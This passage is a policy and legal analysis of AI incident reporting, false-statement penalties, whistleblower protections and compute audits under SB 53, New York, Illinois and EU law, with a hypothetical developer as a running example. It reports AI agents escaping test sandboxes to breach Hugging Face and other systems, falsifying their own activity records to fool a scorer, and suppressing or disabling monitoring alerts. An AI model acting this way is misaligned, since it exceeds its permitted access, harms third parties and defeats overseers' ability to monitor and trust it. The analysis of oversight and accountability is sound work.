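| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Emailed 10 September, read 11 September | Late September, from the Prime Minister |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
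| Meta test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late July or early August, from Meta |
| Google test incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown, from the press |

### Whether California's law required a report

On 10 August a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these.

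The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to dismiss. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published by KQED, says that the law expressly excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke this deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. To be reportable, the deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. The state official gave his view 16 days before those findings came out.

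The other incidents do not appear to meet the definition either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures did not trigger the law, and Mission Local reports the same about the German website. The Medicare access injured nobody. Too little is known about Google's incident to judge.

A wider definition alone would not have fixed the Medicare delay. SB 53 reports go to the state of California, so Services Australia might still not have been told. The 15-day limit also starts at discovery, so a developer that rarely searches its records can report later and still comply than one that searches them every day. OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, but the 55 days before that discovery would not have counted toward the limit.

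No one is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report over any of these events. The state does not have to publish individual reports, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the 2027 summary lists no incidents, that could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that companies failed to report incidents.

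A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, saying that lawmakers had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, and to conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This change would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the Medicare access, but perhaps not a hijacked website that held nothing confidential. OpenAI made the request at least nine days after recording the Medicare incident and 20 days before telling Services Australia about it.

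### Why candid companies look worse

These cases are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, or to which company has the most, because researchers can study only the ones that somebody found and made public:

incidents the public hears about = incidents × share discovered × share disclosed

Suppose Larkmoor has 10 incidents in a year, discovers eight and discloses all eight. A rival has 20, discovers two and discloses one. The public hears of eight incidents at Larkmoor and one at the rival, which had twice as many.

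KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had no incidents. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards, and Google's came out later. The disclosures clustered between July and September may therefore be due as much to more searching as to more incidents. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, so its count could rise even if no new incidents occur.

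Disclosure can also expose a company to legal scrutiny. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI, quoting its own admission about accounts on other services and telling it to preserve all related records, including any about earlier intrusions. Asking for records of earlier intrusions is a sensible way to protect evidence of undisclosed cases, but a company that had admitted nothing would have been less likely to receive such a letter.

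Some disclosures are better evidence of candour than others. OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part in the Hugging Face breach secret, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. Its disclosure in the Medicare case came much later and drew more criticism for its timing, but OpenAI could probably have stayed silent, because nobody in Australia appears to have noticed the access before OpenAI's email.

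## Penalties and liability for false statements

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November 2026, accusing the company of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Both claims in the suit rest on general California law, although SB 53 has its own ban on false statements. That ban and the matching ones in New York and Illinois are narrow and usually do not cover a wrong compute or revenue figure.

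### What the state bans cover

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both bans extend beyond official filings, so a developer can break the law in a blog post or an interview. However, under the penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the act, smaller developers face no fine for lying about catastrophic risk.

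To fine Larkmoor, the Attorney General would have to prove that it was a large frontier developer and that it made a statement on one of those subjects that was false or misleading in a way that mattered. He would not have to prove that Larkmoor meant to deceive. The exception for honest mistakes, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the late concessions to the bill's opponents, applies only if the speaker acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Suppose Larkmoor's chief scientist sincerely tells a reporter that the company's models cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but she has not read last week's test report, which found that they can. A court could well decide that her statement was not reasonable, even though she made it in good faith.

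Compute and revenue are not among the listed subjects. Suppose Larkmoor announces that it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations when the true total is 1.08 × 10^26. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for risk, but a court would have to read the words very broadly to call this a statement about catastrophic risk. The false total would matter more if Larkmoor's framework promised tests for biological misuse on every model above 10^26 operations and the company said it had followed the framework, because the statement about compliance would then be false too. A similar case for revenue is hard to imagine.

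A developer that relies on a wrong figure to stay outside the rules faces a different liability. If Larkmoor is in fact a large frontier developer, it must publish a framework and has not done so, which is itself a violation. The good-faith exception covers only the ban on false statements, so an honest miscount is no defence, though it should lower the fine, which depends on severity. The state would still have to discover the true total before it could impose a fine.

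New York's ban has the same wording and exception. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for large frontier developers.

New York also has a rule that could penalize a wrong figure directly. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a developer that fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day. The rule is not limited to catastrophic risk and has no good-faith exception. If the state's new AI office required developers to report training compute in the statement, a false total left uncorrected for a year would cost Larkmoor $365,000.

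The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. It can impose the daily penalty after a hearing, but the larger fines require a lawsuit by the state's Attorney General. The office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. Large developers share the office's running costs, so it depends less on the state budget than many new regulators do.

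Illinois also leaves civil penalties to its Attorney General and bars private lawsuits under the act. A developer that files no disclosure statement there owes $1,000 a day, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. In all three states, an investor or competitor with proof that a developer lied would have to persuade a state official to pursue these penalties.

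### Wrong answers to the European Commission

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The rule covers more than statements about risk, so a provider can be fined for giving a wrong compute total. Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. Breaching either duty can bring the same fine, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

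The Commission would have to show at least negligence. Its guidelines accept compute estimates within 30 per cent, so a provider that reports 1.1 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 has probably done nothing wrong. A provider that reports a tenth of the true total because of a misplaced decimal point has probably been negligent.

### How large the fines are, and how courts count violations

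A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The table shows how long such a company needs to earn the amount of each maximum penalty. The last row covers the general consumer law that California used against OpenAI.

| Rule | Does it reach a wrong compute figure? | Maximum | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the figure makes a statement about catastrophic risk or the framework false | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
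| RAISE Act, general penalty | Same | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Yes, if the state's form asks for it | $1,000 a day | 10 minutes for a full year of penalties |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 11 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Only if the figure is likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation | 4 seconds |

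Both states' maximum penalties were once $10 million. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) reproduces the original New York text, which contains that figure. A fine of $1 million deters little unless the state can count many violations.

SB 53 does not define a violation, so a repeated false statement might count as one violation or several. Suppose Larkmoor falsely writes in its transparency report that outside experts tested its safeguards against biological misuse, and repeats the claim in two blog posts and three interviews. If each statement counts separately, the maximum penalty is $6 million in California. In New York it would be $16 million, or $6 million if "subsequent" means after a court has already found a first violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $16 million in about seven hours.

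It is also unclear whether a framework missing for a year counts as one violation or 365. In New York, one seems more likely, because the legislature set a daily penalty for the disclosure statement but not for the framework.

California's courts have much more experience counting violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims, regardless of how many different claims were made. Counting this way can turn a small penalty per violation into a very large total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation. It struck out another $42 million for sales conversations because the state had no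 evidence of what the salespeople said.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first by any state over the AI attacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

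The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission and made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), says that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

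The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not require a false statement, so it could succeed even if a court found all of OpenAI's public assurances accurate.

The state supports both claims with OpenAI's own report to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public statement refers to "80 known incidents", and his office elsewhere called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Both descriptions sound a little worse than what OpenAI reportedly said.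 An agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anybody, and the public has not seen a list of the 80 cases.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. His office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says in its complaint that the company supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard, citing CyberScoop. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that it had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

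OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. The other laboratories' breaches support his first point but do not refute the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading.

Bonta is asking for court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted a violation for each Californian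 who read a misleading assurance, and a million had, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state would need evidence that so many people saw the statements, and the judge could still set a much lower amount.

The orders and the evidence may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that pre-trial discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", though Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. On 22 November Bonta described the case in his weekly newsletter, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no new filing.

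### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

The state could have sued directly for SB 53's $1 million penalties or cited a breach of the act as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The accounts by the Associated Press, Reuters and the Los Angeles Times do not mention the act. Bonta has not publicly explained this choice, but the wording of the two laws suggests several reasons.

The state's emergency office had already said that the breach did not count as a critical safety incident, which made it hard to claim that OpenAI had failed to report one. A claim that OpenAI had made false statements would have had to connect its assurances to catastrophic risk. An assurance that tests run under strict controls might qualify as a statement about managing such a risk, but OpenAI would dispute that. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law does not require a connection to catastrophic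 risk.

The good-faith exception would also have helped OpenAI. If the company merely missed the warning signs, it may have believed its own assurances, and the two sides would then argue over whether that belief was reasonable. Under the older law, the state only has to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public.

The two laws also differ in their remedies. SB 53 provides for fines but not for orders to make testing safer, which Bonta appears to want most. Its penalties are 400 times higher per violation, but a case under the older law may involve many more violations.

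The duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so the state could still add a claim under SB 53. One possible basis is OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint cites this report, according to the Associated Press. To treat the agents' conduct as an unreported critical safety incident, the state would have to prove, among other things, that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

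### Lies to federal agencies, investors and customers

Several older laws cover false statements that the AI laws do not. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. It covers any subject, including compute, and would have applied to the reports that companies owed under President Biden's executive order, but it does not normally apply to filings with a state. New York has its own crime of knowingly filing a false written statement with a public office. Prosecutors can use these laws against the employee who signs, whom a corporate fine does not punish, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew the statement was false.

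Securities law's general anti-fraud rule applies to both private and listed companies, and requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that offers shares to the public is also liable for material errors in its registration statement, even honest ones. If Larkmoor sold $10 billion of shares after falsely claiming that outsiders had tested all its models, and the price fell 5 per cent when the truth came out, investors could claim up to $500 million, which is 500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

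This rule should make AI developers' revenue figures more reliable as they prepare to list their shares, because the registration statement must include audited accounts. It will do less to make compute totals reliable, since a company can leave them out unless investors would need them. The rule also mainly punishes statements that make a company look better to investors, and a developer that understates its compute to a regulator may not have misled its shareholders.

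The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove intent, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can get an order, and each violation of that order can then cost the company more than $50,000. Myrow reports that the commission is investigating the whole AI industry, though such inquiries can take years.

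Other states have consumer laws like California's, with different penalties. New York's allows $5,000 per violation of its advertising rules, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and names OpenAI's chief executive personally.

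### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company can avoid false statements by saying less. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the law's ban on false statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence in interviews and blog posts is probably safest. Companies have the same reason to keep their frameworks vague. If Larkmoor promises to run five named tests before every release and runs only four, it has broken the law, but almost nothing it does would breach a promise of "appropriate testing". In its dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI could defend its release by calling its own framework ambiguous.

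The objection seems right about voluntary statements but less convincing about required ones, because a large developer cannot stay silent about its risk assessments in a transparency report. A vague statement can also be misleading. A company must publish material changes to its framework, so outsiders can see if its promises get weaker. The good-faith exception should reassure a company that wants to speak openly about uncertain risks.

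California lets developers decide how precise their promises are. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes" how the company approaches ten subjects, and the Assembly committee's analysis says the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.Law, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles those subjects. Under that wording, New York's Attorney General could treat a very vague framework as a missing one and seek a fine without proving that any sentence in it was false.

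The older laws encourage vagueness as well. Courts often dismiss investors' claims over phrases such as "committed to safety", holding that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A compute total is much easier to prove false, and the state laws do not require one, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise Larkmoor not to publish it.

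## Whistleblowers as a check on reported data

A company's lawyers can keep a compute total out of every public document, but the engineers who ran the chips know it. Those engineers also know about discarded runs, and the people who tested the model know which results the company left out. Perhaps only a few executives and lawyers know why Larkmoor stopped a run at 9.7 × 10^25 operations or put its training in a joint venture, and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality.

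Tips from insiders can also help a regulator choose which reports to investigate. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, ten of them false. Insiders question three of the false reports and, by mistake, two accurate ones. Investigating those five would uncover three false reports, while auditing five at random would uncover half a false report on average. Insiders can also identify a developer that should have filed a report but didn't.

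### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw) for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. A broad reading covers security staff, because the Labor Code's list of incidents includes theft of a model's weights that causes loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. Neither reading covers contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

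A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The belief may be wrong, as long as it was reasonable.

The section protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can go to the authorities without first reporting to the company. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The section does not protect reports to the press, so it would not have protected any OpenAI employees who may have been among the unnamed sources who spoke to journalists about the Hugging Face breach.

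Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Using the channel requires only good faith, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use it properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company punished her. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify the person. If only twelve people had seen Larkmoor's compute log, the company could narrow the source of a report about it to those twelve.

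Suppose Larkmoor fires a covered employee three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General. In court, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. Larkmoor then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding, it must consider whether her treatment would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

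If she wins, the court can make Larkmoor pay her lawyers. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum fine for a false statement. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the section for not spelling out back pay or damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee who wins could get damages under existing law.

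### An engineer who knows the total is wrong

An engineer at Larkmoor knows that a model took 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train. The company's lawyers have recorded 9 × 10^25 and concluded that SB 53 does not apply. Larkmoor earned $800 million last year, so the correct total would make it a large frontier developer. The engineer builds data pipelines, has no safety duties, and thinks the model is harmless.

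A whistleblower who has seen no catastrophic danger would have to report a violation instead. The missing framework is a violation, but the wrong number alone is not.

She is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside its definition. According to the Institute for Law & AI, section 1102.5 also covers employees who report a misleading statement about a framework or a failure to report a critical safety incident.

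However, her protection depends on where the numbers fall relative to the threshold. If Larkmoor had recorded 1.1 × 10^26 and the truth was 1.4 × 10^26, it would be over the threshold either way, so the lower figure would not hide a missing framework. She would need some other breach to report, such as a false statement to investors. The case is harder if the total passes 10^26 only when recomputation is included. A court could still find her belief reasonable, but she could not be sure of that beforehand.

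Employees may not know whether SB 53's whistleblower section binds their employer, since it applies only to frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. Employees at other companies would have needed their employer's unpublished compute total to be certain of its status. California's general whistleblower law is safer for them to rely on because it applies to employers of every kind. But SB 53 requires developers to explain its protections only to covered employees, so other employees might never learn that they have any protection.

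### Whether the harm standard is too high

Critics object most to the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate events. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, unless the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Luskin expects companies to contest each of these conditions in court, which would make cases slow and expensive.

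In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. The breach killed nobody, and few employees could have said in advance whether it might cause $1 billion of damage.

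Under the statute, whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, although Luskin says they would have to show that it is. The Institute for Law & AI calls the statute's standard friendly to whistleblowers. It also sees some benefit in protecting the people who work on these risks, because their reports should be better informed. The legislature had considered a higher bar of 100 people in an earlier draft on LegiPlex, although that draft opened the internal channel to any employee.

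The critics still seem right about warnings of danger, because an employee should not have to estimate a death toll before knowing whether it is safe to speak. Their objection is much weaker when a company's report is inaccurate or missing, because an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 does not have to show that it could hurt anyone.

### Protection in Europe, New York, Illinois and Congress

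The last column of the table shows whether each law would protect the engineer if she worked where it applies.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | Does it cover the understated total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's own section | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Not unless she is a covered employee |
| California's general law | Any employee | A breach of the law | Yes, if the total hid a breach |
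| New York's general law | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Yes, if the total hid a breach |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Employees | A breach of SB 315 | Yes, if the total hid a breach |
| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone with a work-related link, including contractors and shareholders | A breach of the AI Act | Yes, if the model is above 10^25 operations |
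| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably not |

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets staff reply through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

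The engineer's case is simpler in Europe, where a false compute total can itself be a breach. But if she works in San Francisco, reporting through the European channel may be risky. The national laws implementing the directive would probably not bind her employer there, and California's general law protects only reports about breaches of American law.

New York's AI bill originally included its own whistleblower protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). These do not appear to be in the final act, so insiders depend on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's law in some ways. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that an employee needs only a reasonable belief in a breach or danger, and the law sets no minimum number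 of victims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) notes that former employees and independent contractors can also use it. A court can award punitive damages and lost future pay, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*.

Illinois follows California in protecting covered employees and requiring an internal reporting channel. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of a breach of SB 315. Employees can sue under that Act, whereas SB 315 itself creates no private right to sue. The protections begin a year before the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so employees will have fewer kinds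 of breach to report in 2027 than later.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers nationwide the right to warn of a "substantial and specific" danger without estimating how many people it might kill. It would also override agreements that force employees into private arbitration, which Luskin says SB 53 permits. But it would do little for the engineer, because she sees no danger and a missing state framework does not breach federal law.

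Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in a 50 to 46 vote on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters, who come from both parties, would have to reintroduce it.

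### How often insiders expose fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of the subject, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, so it does not show how often employees knew and stayed silent.

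In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who spoke up was publicly named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

Rewards seem to make a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, which applies to much of American health care, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap fits what economic theory predicts, though health care may also differ in other ways.

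The SEC has run its own award programme since 2011. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its annual report to Congress. In the year to that month, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Most tips lead to no award, and an AI regulator with a handful of staff would struggle to sort even a small fraction of 25,000.

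These figures show that tips help the SEC win cases, but they don't measure whether companies behave better as a result. Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) offers some evidence that they do. It compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with others whose employees could already earn them under state laws, and found fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies.

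Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers rewards. An employee who reports that Larkmoor gave investors a false compute total might earn an SEC award, but would usually get nothing for reporting that the company used a false total to avoid a state reporting duty.

### Confidentiality agreements and employees' shares

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In an open letter that June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

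SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. Larkmoor could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop its engineer from reporting a missing framework to the Attorney General, but it might still be able to enforce one if she told a journalist.

Retaliation is hard to prove even without such an agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her concerns played no part. She denies discriminating. Sayidali and colleagues argue that disputes like this discourage other staff from speaking up because almost nobody can prove the motive. SB 53's burden of proof would help in such a case, but only if the employee had made a report that the law protects.

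Owning shares discourages employees from reporting, even if gagging clauses are banned. Suppose Larkmoor's engineer owns $500,000 in shares and will receive another $1.5 million in shares over the next three years if she keeps her job. If she reports the missing framework and loses her job, she forfeits the $1.5 million unless she wins in court. If the news also lowers Larkmoor's value by 10 per cent, she loses $50,000 on the shares she already owns. Colleagues with similar holdings lose the same amount and may resent her for it.

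Awards on the SEC's model would not make up for this under SB 53, because the fines are too small. The SEC's rule requires more than $1 million in sanctions, so one maximum fine of $1 million would not qualify. Two maximum fines would allow an award of at most $600,000. In Europe, a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million, and a 10 per cent award would be $60 million, but the EU does not pay awards either.

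The industry's small size adds to the risk, because only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations and an engineer known for reporting her employer may struggle to find similar work. There is little good survey evidence on whether laboratory staff know their rights or trust the internal channels. Public examples such as Kokotajlo's come from people who were willing to speak, so they are weak evidence about colleagues who stayed silent.

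## Independent audits

An outside auditor could ask Larkmoor for its compute log, so no engineer would have to risk her job to reveal it. No American law clearly requires such an audit. Most audits that governments and companies have announced cover safety practices, and a developer could pass one even if it had reported the wrong compute total.

### Two kinds of audit

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised. If Larkmoor promises in its framework to run five tests on every model above 10^26 operations, the auditor checks whether it ran all five. A numerical audit checks whether a reported figure is correct by recalculating it from the original records.

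Suppose Larkmoor records a model at 9 × 10^25 operations but leaves out its reinforcement learning. A compliance auditor who accepts that figure will find nothing missing, because under the framework Larkmoor promises no tests for a model of that size. A numerical auditor would find the omitted reinforcement learning, calculate a total of 1.08 × 10^26, and discover that Larkmoor had skipped all five tests.

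### How to audit a compute total

None of the three states has set out a procedure for a numerical audit, but the main steps follow from how developers count.

The auditor should choose which model to audit from a list of every large computing job, not a list of products. Otherwise Larkmoor could submit a flagship model of 2 × 10^26 operations, which everyone agrees is covered. The auditor should look most closely at models recorded just below the threshold, including any the company never released.

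The auditor then compares two sets of records. Job logs, which software writes automatically, show which chips ran which program and for how long. Invoices show how much chip time the company paid for. If the company owns its chips, the auditor can use purchase records and electricity bills instead. Suppose Larkmoor's invoices for the project total 113 million chip-hours. The main run used 50,000 chips for 60 days, which is 72 million chip-hours. At the same speed, the other 41 million could have performed 5.2 × 10^25 operations. If about 8 million of them were used for training, total training compute would pass 10^26 operations.

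So the auditor has to find out what the chips were doing in those 41 million hours. In this example, 14 million went to reinforcement learning, 7 million to the six days of training that Larkmoor discarded, 4 million to synthetic data and 16 million to trial runs. The state laws mention only reinforcement learning, so the auditor should list each item separately and let the regulator decide which ones count.

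The auditor can also recalculate the main run's compute from parameters and tokens. The auditor can easily count the parameters in the saved model, but the token count depends on Larkmoor's data logs. If Larkmoor had understated its tokens by a third, the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and imply that the chips ran at 23 per cent of their peak speed. The auditor could time a few minutes of the same job, measure 35 per cent, and ask Larkmoor about the difference.

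The auditor next traces the model's earlier versions. A training run starts either from random numbers or from a saved copy of an earlier model, which the job's settings normally name. The auditor follows these links back to a run that started from random numbers and adds up the operations along the way. A merged model has several branches. If two merged versions share a base that took 7 × 10^25 operations and each had 10^25 of later training, the correct total is 9 × 10^25, but following only one branch gives 8 × 10^25.

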